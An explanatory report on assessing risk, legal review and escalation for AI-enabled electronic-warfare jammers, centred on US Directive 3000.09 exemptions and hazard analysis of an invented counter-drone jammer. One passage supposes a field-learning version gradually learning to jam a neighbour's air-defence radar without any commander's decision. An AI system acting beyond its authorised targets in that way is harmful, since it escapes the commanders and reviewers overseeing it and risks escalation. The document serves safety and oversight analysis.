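# Assessing risk, assigning responsibility and controlling escalation in military AI, with electronic warfare as the test case

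## Electronic warfare, AI and the kinds of risk

Military AI is software that does part of a soldier's perceiving or judging, such as recognising an object, ranking a threat or picking a response. Before using such software, an armed force has to settle how much harm it could do, who will answer for that harm, and whether the software's actions could widen a conflict. Electronic warfare (EW), which US documents now often call electromagnetic warfare, is the military use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals to sense, disrupt or protect. It makes these questions harder to settle than usual because signals change within milliseconds, which gives commanders a strong reason to let machines respond without waiting for a person, and because a machine's mistake can affect people who have no part in the fight.

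### Attack, protection and support

A radar sends out a pulse and measures the echo. A radio picks up what somebody else has sent. Both have to pull a faint wanted signal out of everything else on the air, and jamming makes that impossible or unreliable. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, separates the two cases: a radar jammer confuses the returning echo, while a radio jammer overpowers the transmission. (Karen Haigh is an engineer and co-author of a textbook on AI in EW.)

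The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides electronic warfare into electronic attack, electronic protection and electronic support. Electronic attack, which includes jamming, degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum, the range of electromagnetic frequencies. Electronic protection keeps the spectrum open for one's own forces. *Electronic Warfare*, an IEEE overview, gives examples such as spreading a signal across a wide band, steering an antenna so that it receives almost nothing from the jammer's direction, and limiting how long and how strongly one's own side transmits. In electronic support, operators try to detect an adversary's radar and radio transmissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare*, and they catalogue what they find.

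The parts overlap in practice. Planners use the catalogue from electronic support for both protection and attack. Jamming a radar is electronic attack even when it is meant to shield friendly aircraft, so a commander can sincerely call the jamming defensive while the people being jammed experience it as an attack.

### From stored libraries to cognitive systems

The receiver in a conventional EW system measures a signal, compares the measurements with a stored library of known emitters, and reports the best match. In older systems, the operator then selects a technique suited to that emitter, and the hardware runs it as a fixed sequence. Couture (2026), writing for a company that sells the newer kind of system, points out in *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot* that conventional systems cannot respond to a waveform that nobody has recorded before.

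Even good equipment can fail to identify a known threat. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, reports a US Air Force colonel's account of F-35 fighters patrolling NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The crews knew that a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system was there, and intelligence agreed, but the jet would not identify it. The colonel said the SA-20 might have been running in a "war reserve mode", a setting kept back for wartime so that nobody can record it earlier. The jet flagged the unknown object, and personnel then updated the data and loaded it back in. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, from the US research institute RAND, finds that the newest threats call for much faster updates than the American reprogramming organisation was built to deliver.

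Cognitive EW is the proposed remedy. Its software classifies signals and chooses responses, including to signals absent from its library. In the cycle Haigh describes, the system first assesses the situation by fusing sensor data, classifying emitters, marking anomalies and trying to infer what each emitter is for. It then chooses a response, which now takes a large search instead of a lookup because a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 controllable settings. After transmitting, it compares the predicted effect with the observed one, and a system that learns uses the difference to adjust its predictions.

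The cycle takes seconds or less because the targets change frequency quickly. India's defence research organisation wants a jammer that can counter radios changing frequency up to 2,000 times a second, according to The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*. A person can't approve a separate response to each change, but can approve the engagement as a whole or the rules for it.

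A large neural network cannot learn from a single example during a mission, so Haigh suggests training it beforehand, freezing nearly all of it, and updating only a small final classifier in the field. The system needs to learn from so little data because a rarely used radar mode may kill before anyone has observed it several times. Even a modest update matters to an assessor, though, because the classifier decides what a signal is, and changing it can lead the system to jam a signal it would previously have ignored.

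### AI, approval and change after fielding

The word "cognitive" is a poor guide to what a product does. Haigh reserves it for systems that learn after deployment and work with minimal human supervision, although she treats cognition as a spectrum and advises builders to move along it in small steps. Trevithick applies it to several tiers, from systems that record an unknown emission for specialists to study to systems that analyse the emission, update themselves in flight and perhaps pass the update to other aircraft. An assessor will learn more by asking about three properties separately.

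One question is whether the system uses AI at all. AI includes more than machine learning, as Haigh stresses in JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026). Planning and scheduling software also counts, even if it has never learned from data.

Another question is whether the system acts without a person's approval. This doesn't require AI. A simple jammer can use a stored technique whenever a signal matches its library, with no model and no one approving each use. The US category of "autonomous weapon system" is based on this property, covering weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

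The last is whether the system changes after fielding. Engineers may change it by loading an update, or it may change its own model using data it receives in use, which is field learning in the strict sense. The difference matters because somebody can test or refuse an update before engineers load it.

Real programmes combine these properties in different ways, and their owners disclose them unevenly:

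- **Project Overwatch.** Lockheed Martin (2026) flew an AI model on an F-35 that identified ambiguous emitters and put its answer on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. So it uses AI and it changes between flights, but it only informs the pilot, and people on the ground make the changes. Trevithick adds that the full time from collecting the data to reloading the jet is unknown.
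- **StormShroud.** This British drone supports crewed fighters by jamming enemy radars. The RAF describes it as a Tekever AR3 aircraft carrying a jamming payload from Leonardo. Pollard (2025), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that it can operate autonomously at range, where it confuses or jams radar, and withholds the exact nature of that autonomy. Pollard mentions neither AI nor learning.
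- **Deceptor.** In a US Army experiment, L3Harris (2026) put this small jammer on several drones, which located radio threats with AI-enabled sensing and then jammed them. The company calls the capability autonomous. It does not state whether a soldier approved each transmission, or whether the software can change after delivery.

StormShroud is the clearest case of action without direct control, but the public record does not show whether it contains any AI. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* describes the reverse case, the RAF's Project DEEP THOUGHT, in which AI analyses EW data to support commanders' decisions.

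Each property creates a different risk. A learned model can fail on unfamiliar signals in ways its builders did not foresee. When a system acts without human approval, no one has the chance to catch such a failure before it does harm. If the system changes after fielding, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. A review that checks only whether a system uses AI can miss the last two risks.

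### Risk and escalation

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how probable it is. A jammer that briefly interrupts a farmer's radio every week is risky, and so is one that might, once in many years, help to start a war. Ranking them sensibly requires both severity and probability. A probability of one error in a thousand also means little without a base, such as "per signal", "per day" or "per deployment".

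Escalation is a harder kind of harm to identify because it depends on what someone else thinks. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines it as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, a small act of a new kind may qualify even though heavier fighting of a familiar kind may not. The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation, which call for different remedies.

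*Deliberate* escalation happens when a side more or less knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or send a message. The remedy is deterrence, which means convincing the opponent that the step will leave it worse off.

*Inadvertent* escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and the opponent unexpectedly sees the act as crossing a threshold. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia only because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Deterrence doesn't help in such cases because nobody has chosen to escalate. Each side has to learn where the other's thresholds lie.

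*Accidental* escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The remedies for accidents are reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and training.

If a commander orders a jammer near a border to jam the neighbour's radar, knowing how the neighbour will react, the escalation is deliberate. If the jammer blocks drones as intended but the neighbour mistakes the jamming for the start of an air raid, the escalation is inadvertent. If the jammer misclassifies the neighbour's radar as a drone's control link and jams it, the escalation is accidental. Software that acts alone blurs the line between inadvertent and accidental escalation, because its commander intended it to jam whatever it classified as hostile but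 did not intend this particular jamming transmission. *Dangerous Thresholds* allows for such mixtures and treats the three mechanisms as ideal types.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair reason to be less alarmed about the unintended kinds of risk. However, the argument mostly concerns the probability that war breaks out, and the article accepts that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. Where the other side has nuclear weapons, even a low probability of war matters because the harm would be very large.

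### Why electronic warfare is an awkward case

The direct effects of jamming usually injure nobody and end when the transmission stops. Most jamming would therefore rank near the bottom of a severity scale that counts deaths and wrecked equipment. But the indirect effects may be irreversible, for example if an aircraft loses its navigation signal on approach or an ambulance crew misses a call.

Jamming also reaches beyond its target. In open space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power, and the power never drops to zero. A distant receiver may still be disrupted if the signal it wants is weak, and satellite navigation signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Military and civil users also operate on neighbouring frequencies. The Indian jammer is to cover 30 to 6,000 megahertz,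 a range that includes air-traffic radio, satellite navigation and mobile phones as well as its military targets. EW planners therefore need a list of protected signals, meaning frequencies or services that a system must not disrupt.

Attribution is also difficult. An operator whose screen fills with noise cannot tell at once whether the cause is an enemy, a friendly transmitter or a fault. Direction-finding equipment can locate a steady jammer, given time, but operators cannot tell from a bearing who ordered the transmission or why. Deception is even harder to attribute, because a deceived radar keeps showing a plausible picture.

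The most serious difficulty is that a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles may also help a government judge whether an attack is coming. *Dangerous Thresholds* recalls the political scientist Barry Posen's prediction in the 1980s that, in a conventional war in Europe, NATO's suppression of Soviet air-defence radars, together with attacks on missile submarines, could cripple Moscow's early warning and leave it fearing a nuclear first strike. The study also describes a smaller, actual case in Bosnia. Once NATO had enough aircraft, it extended its suppression of air defences from the east of the country to the west as a matter of course, but the Serbs saw this as a deliberate and significant escalation. Reversibility helps little in such a situation, because the blinded side may have to decide what to do before its radars are working again.

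### The example jammer

The example jammer is an invented system that protects a military base from drones. It serves as a concrete case for the later steps of an assessment. All its figures are illustrative and describe no real product.

| Feature of the example jammer | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Distance to the border of a nuclear-armed rival | 20 km |
| Distance to a civil airport | 40 km |
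| Signals it classifies | 200 a day |
| Shortest time between its actions | 0.1 seconds |
| Time its operator needs to stop it | 5 seconds |

The closest real system to it is probably Pulsar, made by the US company Anduril. Army Recognition's *U.S. Anduril Reveals Pulsar Electronic Warfare System for 360° Anti-Drone Defense* (2026) describes a tripod-mounted unit that detects and jams small drones in every direction. When Anduril launched the Pulsar family, Breaking Defense (2024) reported the company's claim that AI helps it send out a tailored defence against a new threat within hours or days.

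The example jammer comes in three versions, all of which use AI to classify signals. In the *operator-approved* version, a person approves each transmission. The *supervised* version transmits on its own, using a fixed model, while an operator watches and can stop it. The *field-learning* version also transmits on its own, but updates its model from the signals it receives.

The distances are deliberately awkward. A jammer with the 20 km range required of the Indian system would just reach the border. The airport is twice as far from the base, but aircraft descending towards it may pass much closer.

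During the 5 seconds that the operator needs, the supervised version can act 50 times, so human supervision in this case can prevent the fifty-first action at the earliest.

Two hundred signals a day averages about one every seven minutes, but drones may arrive in groups, and the operator would then have to approve many decisions within a few seconds. At that daily volume, a model that misclassified one signal in a thousand would do so about every five days. Most of those errors might be harmless, such as mistaking one type of drone for another. In the operator-approved version, a person has a chance to catch the rest. In the supervised version, the same mistake can recur each time the same signal appears, but because the mistake doesn't change, engineers can look for it. The field-learning version may correct the mistake, or it may learn from it and begin to misclassify signals that it used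 to classify correctly.

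## Working out which rules and reviews apply

An assessor first has to find out which rules cover a system, and this is harder for a jammer than for a missile. US policy on autonomy applies when a weapon can select or engage targets with some independence. British and Australian policies on military AI apply when a system uses AI. The international duty to review new weapons applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether or not it contains software. A jammer can therefore be covered by only some of these rules.

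### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. People often mistake it for a ban on weapons that act without a human decision. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, says he was wrong. As recently as June 2026, a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

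The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. A jammer may therefore transmit without a person's approval if it passes the right checks.

The directive covers force, "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic", applied by an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. This wording is broad enough to include jamming, which is non-kinetic because it doesn't work by physical impact or blast. However, the directive's exclusions include cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and any system that is not a weapon system. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms and provides no test for whether a platform is armed.

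The autonomy directive expressly mentions non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which suggests that it covers jammers. A programme office that wanted to avoid the directive could still argue that a jammer is not a weapon, or that a drone carrying only a jammer is unarmed. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* lists a separate policy directive for electronic warfare, number 3222.04, but that doesn't exempt jammers from the autonomy directive. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Treating the example jammer as covered is also safer. Wrongly including it would create some unnecessary paperwork, whereas wrongly excluding it would put an unexamined weapon 20 km from a nuclear-armed neighbour.

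### Who selects the target

The next step is to decide whether the system is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Under Directive 3000.09's narrow definition, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a particular model of aircraft is not. An operator who approves jamming against six drones now approaching the base has selected a specific group. If the operator instead approves jamming against any drone of that model until morning, they have only described a type, and the machine will select the targets.

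The operator-approved version of the example jammer is therefore semi-autonomous only as long as its operator keeps approving particular drones or groups. When many drones arrive within seconds, the obvious way to cope is to approve them by type. If the operator does this, the unit is from then on using an autonomous weapon, even though the software hasn't changed.

A semi-autonomous system is exempt from senior review only if its designers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A manufacturer might well sell the operator-approved and supervised versions as one device that can switch between the two modes. Under the directive, that device is an autonomous weapon system even if the base only ever uses the operator-approved mode.

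### The senior review

An autonomous weapon system that has no exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

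Formal development begins at a fixed milestone in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a trial like the US Army's with the Deceptor jammer would not by itself trigger the second review.

At the first review the officials check the design and the plans. They verify, among other things, that:

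- the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment;
- the system will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or go back to the operator;
- the design and the planned use account for risks to "non-targets";
- a preliminary legal review is complete.

By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data or the way units use the system, and the full legal review must be finished.

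For the example jammer, reviewers would consider the civil airport under the check on non-targets. Neither list includes escalation. The Under Secretary for Policy would be a natural person to ask about the neighbour's early-warning radars, but neither list requires anyone to do so. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of system:

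| Paragraph | Exempt system |
|---|---|
| 1.2.d(1) | Semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode |
| 1.2.d(2) | Operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed installation or crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks, and engage only materiel |
| 1.2.d(3) | Operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and engage only materiel |
| 1.2.d(4) | Autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel "in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E" |

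Materiel means equipment, as opposed to people. A saturation attack is one with more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle one at a time.

### Does the non-lethal exemption reach jamming?

At first sight, the exemption in 1.2.d(4) describes a jammer exactly. Jamming a drone's control link is not meant to hurt anyone, nothing strikes the drone, and the drone is equipment. The directive's flow chart leads to the same result because its box for this exemption omits the reference to Directive 3000.03E.

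Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), governs weapons that incapacitate people or equipment while minimizing deaths and lasting damage. When it came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* reported that it does not apply to electronic warfare (EW). This is correct for jamming but slightly too broad, because paragraph 2.b(2) excludes only specific EW capabilities, including jamming, deception, intrusion and radio-frequency countermeasures. The list does not include directed-energy weapons, such as those that disable electronics with microwaves, even though US doctrine usually treats them as a form of electronic attack.

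The exemption in one directive depends on a second directive that does not apply to jammers. The result can be read in two ways.

On the strict reading, a jammer cannot apply force "in accordance with" a policy that excludes it. The exemption then covers devices such as a microwave system for stopping vehicles, and an autonomous jammer needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The drafting supports this reading, because in four other places Directive 3000.09 requires compliance with 3000.03E only "where applicable", and those words are missing from 1.2.d(4).

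On the lenient reading, the phrase means only that users must obey 3000.03E where it applies to them. It doesn't apply to jammers, so a jammer cannot breach it and the exemption holds. This reading fits the flow chart better. It also makes more sense given the exemption's purpose, since it would be odd for a jammer to need approval from three of the most senior people in the Pentagon when a microwave weapon needed only ordinary approvals.

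The strict reading fits the wording better, but the lenient one is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. Outsiders can't settle the question by looking at past practice, because Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have gone through the process, as DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A programme office inside the department can ask the directive's working group, which advises on whether a given system needs senior approval. An office relying on 1.2.d(4) for a jammer should get that advice before formal development, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

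### Where jamming ends and cyber operations begin

The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities matters because the same antenna can transmit for both jamming and cyber operations. Jamming drowns out the signal that a receiver is meant to pick up, whereas a cyber operation sends data that the target's computer accepts as valid and acts on.

A base that wants to stop a small drone could jam its control link with noise, which is electronic attack. It could also transmit a correctly formatted command to land, which the drone obeys. That is much closer to a cyber operation, even though the command is sent by radio. False satellite-navigation signals fall between the two, because the receiver processes them as if they were real, but nobody has tampered with its software. The list in Directive 3000.03E gives some support for calling the use of false signals EW, as it names deception and intrusion alongside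 jamming.

The label determines how much of the directive applies. An autonomous jammer that is exempt from senior review still has to meet all the directive's other requirements, but an autonomous cyberspace capability is exempt from the whole directive, including its rules on human judgment and testing. A software update that let a jammer take over drones could therefore move part of its behaviour outside the directive without changing its hardware. The assessor needs to classify each technique the system can use and review the classification whenever an update adds one. All three versions of the example jammer only jam, so they count as EW.

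### What still binds an exempt system

An exemption under 1.2.d removes little beyond the two senior reviews. Directive 3000.09 still requires designers to allow for appropriate human judgment, and it requires operators to use the system with care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Operators must also be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch it off.

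The system must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. This limit is fairly clear for a missile, but a jammer's signal has no sharp edge, so its area is undefined until someone sets a maximum signal strength at particular places, such as the border and the airport's approach path.

Testing is compulsory too, whatever acquisition route the programme takes. It must include realistic trials against an adaptive adversary and a search for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, engineers must test whether further changes have weakened critical safety features. System safety work follows MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for scoring and accepting risk.

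The department's acquisition guidance must require programmes to document, before formal development and again before fielding, why a system falls under one of the four exemption paragraphs. For a jammer claimed under 1.2.d(4), an honest record would have to explain how the claim fits with 3000.03E. Commanders in the field must obtain the senior approval before using or modifying an exempt system in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

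The use of AI in weapons must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which is that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog for federal agencies, gives reason to doubt that projects consistently meet such duties. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a memo, which the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished from a formal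 instruction. But the office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, so a programme office with an exempt jammer might struggle to get advice.

### A directive under revision

All of this may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

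The deadline passed with no revised directive made public. It was still unreleased in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and a search on 6 December 2026 found no version newer than that of January 2023. It is therefore unknown whether the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force will survive, and the memorandum does not mention it. The update has to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which would favour a simple exemption for jammers. It also has to fit a policy that AI must be reliable and controllable, which would favour more checks on a jammer that rewrites its own model.

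Opinions differ on how much needs changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that idea for electronic attack, software that only labels signals could come under review even where a person triggers the attack. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current text can already adapt to new technology and that he is less worried about the revision than others are. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons.

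Targeting doctrine is moving towards the supervised version of the example jammer. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The passage is in a chapter on the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

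Some senators want to put part of the policy into law, where a department could not rewrite it alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill borrows that phrase from the directive and, like the directive, leaves it undefined. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its AI safety testing.

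For jammers, the incident reports could be the most useful part, because a misdirected jamming signal, unlike a misdirected missile, may leave no physical evidence. Their value would depend largely on whether the final law treats a non-lethal jammer as an autonomous weapon. Section 917 of the same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could build expertise, but an organisation whose purpose is to field such systems would also control their testing. In autumn 2026 the section was still a Senate-only proposal.

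### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and the exemptions in 1.2.d do not remove this duty. The Pentagon has recently been pressing its lawyers to work faster, and a 2026 memorandum calls for counter-drone weapon reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St.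 Kitts Nevis Observer.

The protocol does not define "means of warfare". A narrow reading covers only equipment that can injure people or damage objects, which would exclude many jammers. A broad reading covers any equipment that a force uses to weaken the enemy's ability to fight, which includes jammers. The choice between these readings matters less because the protocol also covers methods of warfare, meaning ways of using equipment. A state that doubts whether a jammer is a weapon can still review the practice of jamming drones near an airport. This is sensible because the likely legal problems come from where and how a force uses the jammer, and hardly ever from the device itself.

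A system that learns in the field is harder to review, because Article 36 concerns *new* weapons and each update makes the model slightly new. Lawyers could not review every update, but if they reviewed only the first model, they would miss any changes it made later. They could instead review the learning process along with fixed limits on what it may change, and repeat the review if engineers alter those limits.

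### When jamming is an "attack"

The strictest rules for protecting civilians apply to attacks, which Article 49 of the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Because the definition includes defence, a base that jams purely to protect itself may still be carrying out an attack in the legal sense. The military term "electronic attack" describes a technique and does not determine whether an operation is legally an attack.

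An act has to be violent to count as an attack, and lawyers generally judge violence by the act's consequences. Jamming that fills a radio operator's headset with noise injures nobody and breaks nothing, so most would say it is not an attack. Jamming that makes a drone crash is different, at least if the crash is the expected result. The same transmission might make one model of drone crash and another fly safely home.

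The law is hard to apply when equipment stops working but suffers no damage. Lawyers have argued about such cases mostly in connection with cyber operations. *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, describes the application of the law to these operations as "not well-settled". It treats temporary or reversible effects as a sign that a cyber operation is not an attack. By analogy, most jamming would not count as an attack, since its direct effect ends with the transmission. The analogy is weaker where the indirect effects are foreseeable and permanent, as when an airliner loses its navigation signal during an approach.

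If the jamming is an attack, the force must direct it at a military objective and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It must not jam if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers usually leave mere inconvenience out of this calculation, so a town losing mobile phone service for ten minutes would probably not count, but a patient dying because nobody could call an ambulance might.

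If the jamming is not an attack, the force does not have to make any such calculation, but it still has duties. Article 48 requires parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, and Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Medical services have their own protection. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, leaves states free to run military radio installations but obliges them, as far as possible, to prevent harmful interference and observe the rules on distress calls. These duties give an operator less exact guidance than the rules on attacks, so an assessor would do well to run the calculation for the airport anyway.

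The law of armed conflict, including the rules on attacks, applies only once there is an armed conflict. The example jammer may spend years beside a tense but peaceful border, where radio and aviation law and the host country's own rules on jamming govern its daily use. The weapons review is a peacetime duty, so the lawyers should cover use in both peacetime and armed conflict before the jammer arrives.

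### Policies that begin with AI

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. Australia's Responsible AI policy for defence also covers AI, and it adds personal accountability for those who use it. Under either policy, an assessor does not have to decide whether jamming is a non-lethal weapon, the question that causes so much difficulty in the American text, because scope depends on whether the system contains AI.

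A policy limited to AI would not cover a simple library-based jammer that transmits without approval. Only the ordinary rules on weapons and safety would apply to it, whereas Directive 3000.09 could treat it as an autonomous weapon system. Outsiders cannot tell whether JSP 936 applies to StormShroud, the RAF's jamming drone, because the RAF has not disclosed whether the drone contains AI.

### Classifying the example jammer

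All three versions of the example jammer use AI, so all three come under the British and Australian policies if those countries use them. All three should also have a legal weapons review. The American classification varies more:

| | Operator-approved | Supervised | Field-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category in Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous, if the operator selects each drone or group | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous; operator-supervised only if someone can stop it in time |
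| Exempt under 1.2.d(1), semi-autonomous | Yes, if it has no autonomous mode | No | No |
| Exempt under 1.2.d(2), local defence | Not needed | Probably, against drone attacks | Doubtful |
| Exempt under 1.2.d(4), non-lethal force | Not needed | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Testing and legal review | Required | Required | Required, but the text does not fit continuous change |

For the supervised version, local defence is a firmer basis for exemption than non-lethal force. The jammer protects a base with people in it, its targets are drones, and 1.2.d(2) does not refer to Directive 3000.03E. However, the exemption covers defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, and a single drone taking photographs may be neither. The definition of "operator-supervised" also requires that the operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The example jammer can take 50 actions before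 its operator stops it, which may be tolerable if every action is aimed at a drone, but much less so if one disrupts an aircraft on approach.

The field-learning version is harder to classify because its behaviour can change while its paperwork stays the same. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a system's algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those that officials approved, and suitable testing after changes. Both rules make sense for updates that engineers load, but neither specifies how much a model may alter itself before the change counts as substantial.

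The exemption for local defence has the same weakness. Suppose the model gradually learns to treat the neighbour's air-defence radar as a drone's control link. The jammer would then jam a radar that is attacking nobody, which is outside 1.2.d(2), without any commander having decided to do so. A programme office could argue that the exemption still holds because the *intended* use is unchanged. It would be wiser to send this version to senior review and set a written limit on which kinds of signal it may ever learn to jam.

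## Finding the ways the system can cause harm

Directive 3000.09 requires system safety work even on a jammer that is exempt from senior review. That work begins with a list of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintended harm. How engineers draw up the list matters because nobody will score, test or guard against a hazard that is missing from it.

Analysts commonly use three methods to find hazards. In fault tree analysis, they start from a bad outcome and work back to its causes. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from each component and work forward to the consequences of its failure. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look at each command that people or software give and ask when it would be dangerous. The three methods reveal different hazards for the supervised version of the example jammer, which transmits on its own while an operator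 watches.

### Fault tree analysis

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* is the leading guide to fault trees. An analyst picks one bad outcome, the "top event", and asks what could cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, until the events are simple enough to count. Gates join the events. An AND gate requires every input to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one.

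Suppose the top event is that the jammer disrupts the airport's navigation signal for more than 10 seconds. This takes three things together (an AND gate):

- The jammer selects the protected frequency. Either of two events can cause this (an OR gate). The classifier may mistake the airport's signal for a drone's control link, with a probability of 0.01 a day, or a technician may enter the wrong frequency band, with a probability of 0.002 a day.
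- The lock-out, a filter meant to block protected frequencies, lets this one through (probability 0.01).
- The operator, who needs 5 seconds to stop the jammer, doesn't notice in time (probability 0.1).

These figures, like the jammer, are invented. The classifier's figure of 0.01 a day assumes the earlier rate of one error every five days, and that one in twenty of those errors is of this dangerous kind.

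Under an OR gate, small probabilities very nearly add, which gives 0.012. Under an AND gate, independent probabilities multiply:

0.012 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000012 a day

That is about once in 230 years. The tree also helps engineers decide where to spend effort. Halving the lock-out's failure rate would halve the risk, while eliminating the technician's mistakes would cut it by only a sixth.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. The classifier, the lock-out and the operator's display might all use the same file of protected frequencies. If the airport changes a frequency and nobody updates the file, all three can fail together. If that happened on one day in 1,000, the airport would lose its signal about once every three years.

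Classic fault trees have no gate for dependent events, according to ReliaSoft's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a software company's guide. An analyst can work around this by adding the outdated file as a separate event, joined to the top event by an OR gate. But the analyst must already know about the shared file, which the tree does not show.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

For an FMEA, engineers list the parts of the system, the ways each part could fail, and what would follow. A few rows for the example jammer might look like this:

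| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Loses sensitivity | Drones reach the base without being noticed |
| Lock-out filter | Stops blocking | The jammer can transmit on protected frequencies |
| Power amplifier | Output too high | Jamming reaches beyond the planned area |
| Link to the operator | Breaks | An order to stop never arrives |
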